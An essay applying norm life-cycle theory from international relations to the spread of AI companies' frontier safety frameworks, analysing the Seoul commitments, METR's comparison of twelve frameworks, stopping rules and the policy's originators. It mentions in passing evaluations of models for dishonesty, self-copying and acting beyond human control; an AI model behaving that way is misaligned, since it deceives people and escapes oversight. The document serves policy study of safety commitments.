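# Norm life-cycle theory and the spread of AI developers' safety commitments

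## How norms spread, and what a frontier safety framework is

Norm life-cycle theory, which comes from the study of international relations, describes how standards of behaviour arise among states, spread from one to another and sometimes become so ordinary that nobody argues about them any more. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) built the theory from existing research, using women's suffrage and the laws of war as their main examples. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctors or states that want to count as liberal.

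Since 2023, something like a norm has emerged among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Under this norm, a responsible developer publishes a document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them, and then acts on that document. Such a document is commonly called a frontier safety framework. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. That count alone doesn't show how far the norm has spread, because a company may publish because it thinks it ought to or because a law will soon require it, and it may or may not act on what it publishes. Life-cycle theory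 gives an order in which to examine these questions.

### Emergence

The theory has three stages, which Finnemore and Sikkink call emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new standard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term, along with "norm cascade". His *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) is about individuals inside one society, and why they recycle, smoke or drop litter. He argued that people often keep to a norm they privately dislike because breaking it would damage their reputation, which makes the norm more fragile than it looks. A small shock makes dissent less risky, a few people speak up, this reduces the risk for others, and soon people face disapproval for keeping to the old norm. Sunstein called this kind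 of rapid shift towards a new norm a norm cascade.

Among states, the norm entrepreneur is often a single person with a cause. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The norm that armies must treat medics and the wounded as neutrals goes back largely to him. He had to argue against an older norm, under which a commander could treat captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think a new norm always has to compete with some existing idea of what is proper. Much of the persuading therefore depends on what entrepreneurs call the issue. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress, since many cultures value male circumcision. They gained support once they spoke of "mutilation" and campaigned under the heading of violence against women.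 Sometimes entrepreneurs break existing standards on purpose, as British suffragettes did when they smashed the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes.

Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for norm entrepreneurs. Empathy is an interest in other people's welfare for its own sake. Altruism is action that helps others at the risk of serious harm to oneself. Ideational commitment is belief in the ideal, whether or not the entrepreneur gains by it. Finnemore and Sikkink add that many entrepreneurs come to see their own interests differently, rather than acting against them, and try to get others to do the same. The Red Cross, for example, had to convince generals that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning wars. This qualification matters for AI because companies with a product to sell have been among the norm's promoters.

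Entrepreneurs also need an organization from which to promote the norm, called an organizational platform. Some build one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others work from an existing organization whose other purposes shape the norms it promotes. At the World Bank, staff economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits. In most cases, someone must also write the norm into specific rules before it can spread widely, because written rules define violations and how others should respond to them. Women's suffrage is an exception, since it spread widely without such rules in most of the world.

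### The tipping point

During emergence, advocates must persuade each new adopter separately. Once the norm reaches a tipping point, the cascade begins, and adoption speeds up and needs less local pressure.

Women's suffrage shows the pattern over a century. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls Conference in the United States, and 1930, or about one every four years. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, or more than two a year. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which found that before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. After 1930, some countries adopted it without such pressure. This change is stronger evidence of tipping than the faster pace, because adoption can speed up for many reasons, while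 adoption without a local campaign means that the push came from outside.

The land-mine ban spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 124 joined the Ottawa treaty that December.

Finnemore and Sikkink draw two tentative hypotheses from cases like these. The first is that tipping rarely happens before about one-third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states were roughly a third of the total in 1930, as were 60 in 1997. The second is that it matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to a ban on them, but France and Britain were, because both produced mines. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical,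 as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a cascade does not need every important state. The norm against land mines cascaded even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

Neither hypothesis is much use for forecasting. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will, a gap that formal threshold models try to fill. Their one-third figure describes what comes before a cascade, so it does not imply that a norm which reaches one-third will tip, and both of their worked examples are norms that succeeded. The total number of states can also change. If twenty states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about sixty states, yet some sixty-eight had adopted women's suffrage by 1950, so new states must have entered the population.

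### Cascade

After the tipping point, imitation takes over from persuasion. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the norm then spreads through socialization, in which those who have adopted it press others to do the same. They reject the idea that it spreads by itself like an infection. Sunstein's cascade works differently, through people revealing what they already thought. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, governments praise and censure one another, and may add sanctions or rewards. Campaign groups and international organizations press for new laws and monitor whether states comply. After states signed the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross went on to help armies teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it gathered and publicized information on violations.

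Socialization works on states because they care about belonging to a society of states. One motive is legitimation. A government that others brand as a rogue loses trust abroad, and it may lose standing at home too, since citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it. Another is conformity, or doing what one's peers do to show that one belongs. A third is esteem, the wish of leaders to be well thought of and to think well of themselves. The theory draws here on psychology, including experiments in which people say things that are objectively false to avoid disagreeing with their group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that findings about individuals are difficult to apply to states, but they argue that campaigners often target leaders personally, by pointing out gaps between what a leader has said and done.

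### Internalization

At the end of a successful cascade, actors follow the norm almost automatically. Few people now discuss whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Law, professional training and habit, rather than campaigns, entrench the norm at this stage. Professions train their members to value certain things above others, and as these professionals fill government offices, policy comes to reflect those values. People who habitually work together on technical tasks also come to trust one another over the years, and that trust can change what they regard as normal, even if no one intended it to.

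Finnemore and Sikkink warn that completing the cycle is not inevitable and that many emergent norms never reach a tipping point.

### Which norms succeed

Their review of the literature identifies several conditions that seem to help norms spread. Clear and specific norms spread more easily than vague or complicated ones. It also helps if prominent states promote the norm. These are usually states that others regard as successful, though not necessarily the strongest. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. States that are unsure of their standing may be the most eager to adopt new norms. A norm also spreads more easily if it fits one that people already accept. For example, an older prohibition on poison strengthened the ban on chemical weapons.

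A norm's content may also affect how well it spreads. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that norms of equal legal opportunity spread especially well, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent or vulnerable people when the chain from cause to harm is short. They use this to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, organized by many of the same people, never reached a tipping point. Norms against smoking also fit the argument, since they grew stronger when the public learned how second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

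Not everyone accepts that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still use, so their horror cannot explain the ban. The disagreement is hard to resolve from successful cases alone, because almost any norm that has succeeded can look inevitable in hindsight.

### How to tell that a norm exists

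Norms cannot be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of them in the justifications actors give. A norm carries a shared moral judgement about what good people do or do not do, so actors who break one feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is again the land mine. The United States went on using mines in South Korea but gave reasons why it had to, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against them.

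The rule also requires measuring the norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the argument is circular. For example, an observer might take the twelve published frameworks as proof that AI developers have a norm of publishing, then cite that norm as the reason the twelve companies published. Independent evidence would have to come from what companies and their critics say when a framework is late or thin, or when a company changes it.

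This method gets harder to use in the last stage of the life cycle. People don't comment on a fully internalized norm, because nobody thinks of breaking it, but they also don't comment on a norm that doesn't exist. Telling the two apart requires looking at how companies behave. The norm may be very strong if a company keeps its promises and nobody remarks on it, but it is probably weak or absent if a breach also goes unremarked.

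Finnemore and Sikkink caution that calling something a norm doesn't mean approving of it, since slaveholders thought slavery was appropriate. They also note that what people call one norm is often several. Sovereignty, for example, is a collection of separate rules that has changed over time. AI safety commitments may also be a collection of separate norms, and a duty to publish a framework could spread much faster than a duty to stop work on a dangerous model.

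### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and control severe risks from its most capable models, before and during their use. These risks are mostly help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems acting beyond human control. Most frameworks centre on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, calls if-then commitments. For example, an invented company, Northlight, commits to testing before each release whether the new model could guide a person without scientific training through making a dangerous virus. If it could, Northlight will guard the model's files more closely against theft and add filters that block such requests. If the filters fail in testing, Northlight will not release the model until it has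 better ones.

Companies use different names for their frameworks. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, so anyone asking whether a company follows its framework has to specify the version.

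A norm built on such documents has mixed prospects when judged against the conditions for success. Its promoters are prominent, and it can borrow from established safety practice in aviation and nuclear power. Its weak point is the long causal chain between a model and a victim. A land mine injures the person who steps on it, and campaigners against mines could show photographs. For the harms that frameworks address, someone must first misuse a model to make a weapon, which must then harm a victim, and much of the argument concerns disasters that have not happened.

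### From states to companies

Sunstein's idea was applied first to individuals and then to states. It can reasonably be extended to companies too. Finnemore and Sikkink mention in a footnote that environmental activists sometimes bypass governments and lobby polluting firms directly, as they did with McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers. But several parts of the theory need to be replaced before it fits companies.

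One problem is that there is no definite list of frontier AI developers. "One-third of states" means something because the number of states in the world is fairly definite. The Seoul pledge, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company can drop out of the population just by falling behind its rivals. The signatories can't stand in for that population, because they chose to sign. Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories would be some evidence of whether companies keep their promises, but little evidence of how far the norm has spread beyond the signatories. (Not all twelve publishers were among the original sixteen.) The population is also small. One adopter more or less shifts the share by about half a percentage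 point among 180 states, but by about eight points among twelve companies.

With so few actors, the hypothesis about critical adopters probably deserves more weight than the one-third rule. A company that trains no frontier models resembles a country that neither makes nor uses mines, and its adoption is welcome but changes little. Adoption by a company with one of the most capable models matters much more. The mine ban did some good even without the United States, since every mine that a signatory did not lay was one fewer that could injure someone. Partial adoption offers less protection against some of the harms that frameworks address. If a single leading developer releases a model that helps novices make biological weapons, the restraint of all the others may do little good.

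States and companies also seek approval from different audiences. States look to other states, international organizations and their own citizens. A company's nearest peers are its competitors, whose good opinion it may not especially want, so the approval it needs comes from others. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also name investors, who want to know their exposure to AI risks; businesses that build on the models and could inherit liability; and civil society groups looking for campaign material. Governments can act as socializers here too, and the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul pledge.

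Public scorecards are perhaps the closest equivalent to diplomatic praise and censure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, recommends improvements to companies, and finds that the frameworks in general "have weak teeth". The theory requires someone at the company to care about such judgments, and it is an open question whether executives mind a poor mark as much as heads of state mind being labelled human rights violators.

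Penalties differ the most between states and companies. Companies don't face trade embargoes from their peers, but their employees can quit and criticize them publicly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points to the safety and governance researchers who left frontier laboratories between 2024 and 2026, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Several of the departing researchers said publicly that standards had eroded as successive releases caused no visible harm. Unlike states, companies are also subject to governments that can punish them. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law makes compliance harder to interpret, because a company that publishes a framework for fear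 of a fine may not share the norm.

Keeping the norm also carries a penalty, because a developer that holds back a finished model gives up revenue, and possibly its lead, to a rival that does not. States face similar pressure in arms races, but companies in a fast-moving market face it with every release. Publishing a framework requires giving up little by comparison. Approval and criticism are therefore likely to be enough to get frameworks published, but much less likely to stop a launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposes that future research compare how safety commitments erode under governments and under market discipline.

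## Stating what the norm requires

All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 describe safeguards for released models, but only six contain conditions for halting both the development and deployment of a model whose risks the company cannot control. Some rules may therefore have spread more widely than others, so anyone who says that "the norm" has spread should state each rule separately before counting who has adopted it.

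Finnemore and Sikkink take a useful form for this from the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote that social norms run "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". Applied to AI developers, the form gives five candidate rules:

- Publication rule: a good developer that builds frontier models publishes a frontier safety framework.
- Testing rule: before it releases a frontier model, and at intervals during training and use, a good developer tests the model for severe risks against thresholds it has already stated.
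- Safeguards rule: when a model reaches a threshold, a good developer applies the safeguards it has tied to that threshold.
- Stopping rule: when a good developer cannot keep a model's risks below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model.
- Scrutiny rule: when a good developer makes these judgements, it lets people outside the company check them.

The situations in which a rule applies matter as much as the conduct it requires. The publication rule applies to every frontier developer from the start, and anyone can see whether a company has followed it. The stopping rule applies only once a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards have fallen short, so a company can endorse it for years without giving anything up. The stopping rule also depends on the testing rule, because a company without stated thresholds has no fixed point at which to stop.

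### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The closest thing to an agreed text is the Seoul pledge, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's copy has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions.

In the preamble, signatories undertake to show how they have met the commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks", and they accept a deadline for doing so. The promise is firm, and outsiders can see whether a framework has been published. The preamble adds that a company's approach "may evolve", so a signatory may change its framework if it publishes the update and gives its reasons.

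Paragraphs I and II contain the testing rule. Companies must assess risks before they deploy a model, but before and during training they need to do so only "as appropriate". They must also set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them. The wording is weaker on how companies choose the thresholds. They "should" take advice from trusted actors, explain their choices and give specific examples.

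For the safeguards rule, companies promise in paragraph III to "articulate" how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Read literally, this is only a promise to describe safeguards. In paragraph VI, companies also promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign staff and resources to the work, which implies that they will use the safeguards they describe. Paragraph V, on continued investment in all of this, requires effort and doesn't match any single rule.

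The stopping rule, in paragraph IV, has the strongest wording. Companies will set out processes for going ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". "In the extreme", they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government (2024) featured this promise prominently in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, where the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the risks are below them.

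The wording is weakest on outside scrutiny, although the preamble commits signatories to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. Under paragraph I, companies "should" consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate". Under paragraph VII, they promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks and check that the company follows its framework, so a company that reported no outside involvement would still comply with that paragraph.

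### Which frameworks contain which rules

METR sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements, with quotations for each. These elements differ from the five rules in two places. "Accountability" covers both in-house oversight and outside checks, so its presence in all twelve frameworks is only weak evidence about the scrutiny rule. METR also separates halting deployment from halting development, whereas the Seoul text covers them together.

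The table below grades the wording METR quotes. "Firm" means the company states flatly what it will or must do. "Hedged" means it leaves itself room to decide or puts off the details. "None" means METR lists no such element or, for safeguards, that the company has no stated thresholds to tie them to. "Internal" means METR quotes only in-house oversight or the company's own disclosures. The publication rule has no column because all twelve companies have followed it.

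| Company | Tests against thresholds | Safeguards tied to thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| OpenAI | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Hedged |
| Meta | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Hedged |
| Microsoft | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Internal |
| G42 | Firm | Firm | Hedged | Firm | Firm |
| Google DeepMind | Firm | Firm | Hedged | Hedged | Hedged |
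| Amazon | Firm | Firm | Firm | None | Internal |
| Magic | Hedged | Hedged | None | Firm | Hedged |
| xAI | Hedged | Hedged | Hedged | None | Hedged |
| Naver | None | None | Hedged | None | Internal |
| Nvidia | None | None | None | Hedged | Internal |
| Cohere | None | None | None | None | Hedged |

Eleven of the twelve frameworks contain some condition for halting, but only four contain firm promises on both deployment and development. Even a firm promise can leave much discretion. OpenAI says it does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, yet its chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, may accept whatever risk remains. Naver and Nvidia set conditions for halting but state no thresholds, so it is hard to tell when either would have to stop.

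Two companies made firm commitments to outside review. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, covering only whether it had followed its own procedures, and G42 promised an annual external review of its framework. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing.

Small changes in METR's totals may not reflect changes in the frameworks themselves. Between the March and December 2025 editions of METR's comparison, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. The ninth for deployment was xAI, which had replaced its draft with a finished framework. But METR also credited Cohere with deployment safeguards for the first time in December, while still quoting Cohere's description of its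 document as the first published version, so METR had probably changed its reading of the same framework.

The table also describes the situation in 2025. Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause, so the table's firm entries for Anthropic on halting no longer hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approves of a new tier of capability levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) has added a second document on how its practices fit legal requirements but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

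### Three versions of the stopping rule

Microsoft's version is perhaps the plainest. It says "we will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, until there is a way to reduce it. Like the Seoul wording, the promise covers both development and deployment, and it applies to any risk that Microsoft identifies while using the framework. Staff must also persuade executives that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium before they can release a model.

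METR quotes no outright promise to halt from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company says it will consider a risk acceptable "if, for example", certain conditions are met. Readers can infer that a model which met none of them would stay in the laboratory, but the list is open-ended. The company can also satisfy the condition on security by judging that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. Google DeepMind is firmer about external release, which cannot happen until an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

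xAI uses numbers. Its criteria for release are that a model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and that it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. An outsider with the same questions could check both figures, which is more than most of the other frameworks allow. But the limit on dishonesty is very lenient. The biology and chemistry criterion also measures what the model will answer, rather than what it knows, so a highly capable model can meet it by refusing. METR finds no condition under which xAI would stop developing a model.

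METR counts all three companies among the nine whose frameworks set conditions for halting deployment. The count is correct, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that all nine have made the same promise.

### IBM, Samsung and Nvidia

Even under the publication rule, it is hard to decide whether some documents count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what companies have published, includes Nvidia among the twelve but lists IBM and Samsung separately.

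In February 2025 IBM, a Seoul signatory, published *Trustworthy AI at scale*, a post on its existing AI governance. The post covers ethics principles, data management and a guide to using IBM's Granite models, and says these practices align with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. It contains no thresholds for severe risk and no circumstances in which IBM would hold back a model. METR describes it as a summary of existing practices. If it counted, almost any account of how a company governs AI would satisfy the publication rule, and few large technology companies would fail. The post is still some evidence of a norm, since IBM presented it as a response to Seoul and evidently felt it owed the public something.

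Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and concerns AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a red team look for security problems. The document does not discuss weapons or loss of control. On its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, Samsung says it has fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing this framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name.

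Counting Samsung would mean accepting a document that has the right kind of title but covers a different subject. Leaving it out seems better, but it matters whether the company is labelled "not applicable" or "failed". If Samsung only builds models small enough to run on a phone, the rules may not address its situation, and "not applicable" would be the better label. However, Samsung signed a pledge about frontier AI, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the pledge doesn't apply to it.

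Nvidia is the hardest of the three to place. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed procedure but states that Nvidia has no frontier models in development. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, whereas the Seoul definition also includes models that match them. Nvidia scores each product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores sets the level of oversight. A frontier model would score 5 and need approval from an independent committee, and the document gives Nvidia's own ethics committee as an example.

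Nvidia then scores each hazard out of 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. Oddly for a document about severe risks, the formula has no term for how many people are harmed. Engineering teams choose their own controls, so no score triggers a particular safeguard. METR lists Nvidia under halting development because the document refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

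Including Nvidia thus makes the publication rule look more widely followed without adding a company that now builds frontier models. Excluding it would be defensible on those grounds, but would penalize a company for writing down its procedure before it had to. These choices change the total. Fourteen companies have published something if IBM and Samsung are included, twelve by METR's count, and eleven if Nvidia is also excluded. The number falls to nine if a framework must state thresholds, and to six if it must also state conditions for halting both development and deployment.

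### Whether the norm is clear enough to spread

The publication rule is fairly clear and specific, and both qualities help a norm spread. It needs a definition of a framework to classify the borderline documents, but an observer can then check compliance just by looking at a company's website.

The stopping rule is clearly worded, but each company defines its most important term, intolerable risk, for itself. A ban on land mines, by contrast, means much the same thing to every state that joins. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), read the commitments as a promise to respect thresholds that the company itself considers intolerable. METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

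These differences could lead two companies to treat similar models differently even if both keep their promises to the letter. Meta promises to stop development at its critical threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model with the same abilities, Meta's model would arguably not reach that threshold. OpenAI compares the help a model gives to would-be makers of biological weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so a rival's release would not change the result.

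Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments wanted something more uniform. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called it vital to reach international agreement on the "red lines" for AI development, and Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said thresholds need to be "interoperable". Governments seem to have wanted this too. Freshfields reports that 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the same summit to work towards shared risk thresholds.

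There is a reasonable case for letting companies set their own thresholds. Nobody yet knows what the right thresholds are, and a common figure chosen in 2024 might have been badly wrong. Microsoft gives this as its reason for preferring qualitative thresholds. The law professor Gillian Hadfield praised the Seoul commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI liked their emphasis on refining methods as the science develops. Products also differ, and a test designed for a general chatbot may not suit a coding assistant well. A single limit would have been harder to agree on, since the signatories came from the United States, China, the Gulf and elsewhere, and some would probably have declined to sign.

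Flexibility now could also lead to common standards later, if companies publish their thresholds and critics compare them. Companies have converged to some extent on which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, though it adds that implementation varies. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover biological or chemical weapons. Agreeing on which dangers to test for is useful, but it doesn't settle how much danger is too much, which the stopping rule depends on.

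The weakness of self-set thresholds is most serious when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level even during development, and METR quotes an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Less than two weeks later, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. It was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, Axios reported in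 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

This may be an application of the stopping rule. The framework had not specified the Critical safeguards, so someone still had to write them. But it is unclear whether pausing one large training run counts as halting "further development", and OpenAI decides both what that phrase covers and which safeguards would allow work to resume.

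## Finding who started the norm and where they worked from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a blog post of 26 September 2023, outlines all of the testing, safeguards, stopping and scrutiny rules. METR was then called ARC Evals and was a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which it planned to separate in the following months. The team wanted each developer to state which test results would make it unsafe to keep scaling up its models, what protections it needed, how it would catch warning signs early, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could tell that it was keeping its word. The documents suggest that the norm began with ARC Evals, although a company, Anthropic, had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier, on 19 September.

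### Who had the idea first

In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that inspired its own policy. ARC Evals had not yet published that framework, so Anthropic must have learned of it privately. This acknowledgement is better evidence than METR's later statement that it introduced the concept, because Anthropic could have kept the credit for itself. However, a company may also like to show that outside experts support its policy.

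*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, calls Anthropic's policy "the original example" of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic's policy was the first such document, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that Anthropic also had the idea. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index page on the online forum, says that ARC Evals proposed the policies and Anthropic implemented them.

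ARC Evals had been consulting other parties too. Its post points readers to discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. The idea had apparently reached a company, a legislator and a minister before its authors explained it in public. The main steps up to the Seoul summit were these:

- 7 September 2023: Ian Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, reported on the first months of a British government team whose new advisory board included Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC.
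- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals published its general account of what such policies should contain.
- 27 October 2023: Leading AI companies published the safety policies that Donelan had requested in September, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- December 2023: OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta".
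- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework.

The British request covered nine areas, listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first was "responsible capability scaling", but others included labels for AI-generated material and channels for reporting security flaws. The companies' answers were therefore not necessarily frontier safety frameworks, and counting them all as such would date the norm's spread too early. The number of companies is unclear too. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six, while the page with the policies lists a seventh, Inflection. The government also published voluntary guidance, under which developers would state in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause.

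OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted the form with different degrees of strictness. Karnofsky compared their first frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or below, and would develop it further only if the risk was "high" or below. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. If safeguards were not ready in time, it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. So within eight months of RSP 1.0, Google DeepMind, one of the three best-known developers, had a framework that tied its response only loosely to the danger.

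### What each platform could offer

ARC Evals offered expertise from studying whether AI models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. Barnes's *ARC Evals new report* mentions public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems. The platform seems to have shaped the norm, much as the World Bank's economists influenced which norms the Bank would promote. People who tested models for a living proposed a norm that uses test results to determine when a company must act, whereas a group of lawyers might have started from licensing or liability.

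Christiano seems to have done much of the design work, since METR credits him with much of the "intellectual content and design". He also sat on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce with senior national security figures, which gave him access to government. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals among the Taskforce's first partners.

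Holden Karnofsky helped ARC Evals with framing and language and then tried to persuade companies. In October 2023, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get such policies adopted. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment later gave him a platform for reaching policymakers, and he used it to explain publicly an idea he had mostly promoted in private.

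Anthropic's leaders could demonstrate that a company with products to sell might accept limits on its own research, while evaluators and officials could only argue it. The company's board approved the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and had to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance.

British officials could convene AI developers. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, described capability scaling as a kind of smoke alarm for developers and expected "some agreement with companies" about it at Bletchley (AJ Bell, *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’*). When she opened the summit, she put the subject on the developers' agenda for that afternoon (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). She later told the House of Commons that Britain had secured the publication of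 the main companies' safety policies and that she had been "advocating" capability scaling (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The companies made their joint promise in Seoul, six months after the summit.

These people were connected to one another. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who defended the policies in public that October, disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. ARC Evals had a partnership to evaluate models from the first company to adopt its proposal, and Christiano was advising the government that asked the other companies for their plans.

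So several endorsements within a few weeks came from people who already knew and worked with each other, though none of this shows bad faith. The newsletter Transformer later named METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government among the pioneers of the idea. That list seems fair, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the four came up with the idea independently.

### Selling the idea

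The originators had to find a place for their norm between two existing views. Some people wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI immediately, while others thought it was too early to worry about catastrophe. ARC Evals deliberately appealed to both. It argued that if the tests were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue.

The phrase "if-then commitments" expresses this compromise well. In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called on the major companies to say what safety measures they would take if their systems turned out to have specific "red-line" capabilities. Karnofsky credits the term to another paper, probably this one. But Bengio and colleagues wanted the commitments only as a stopgap until regulation arrived, and they wanted governments to be ready to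 license the most capable systems and pause their development.

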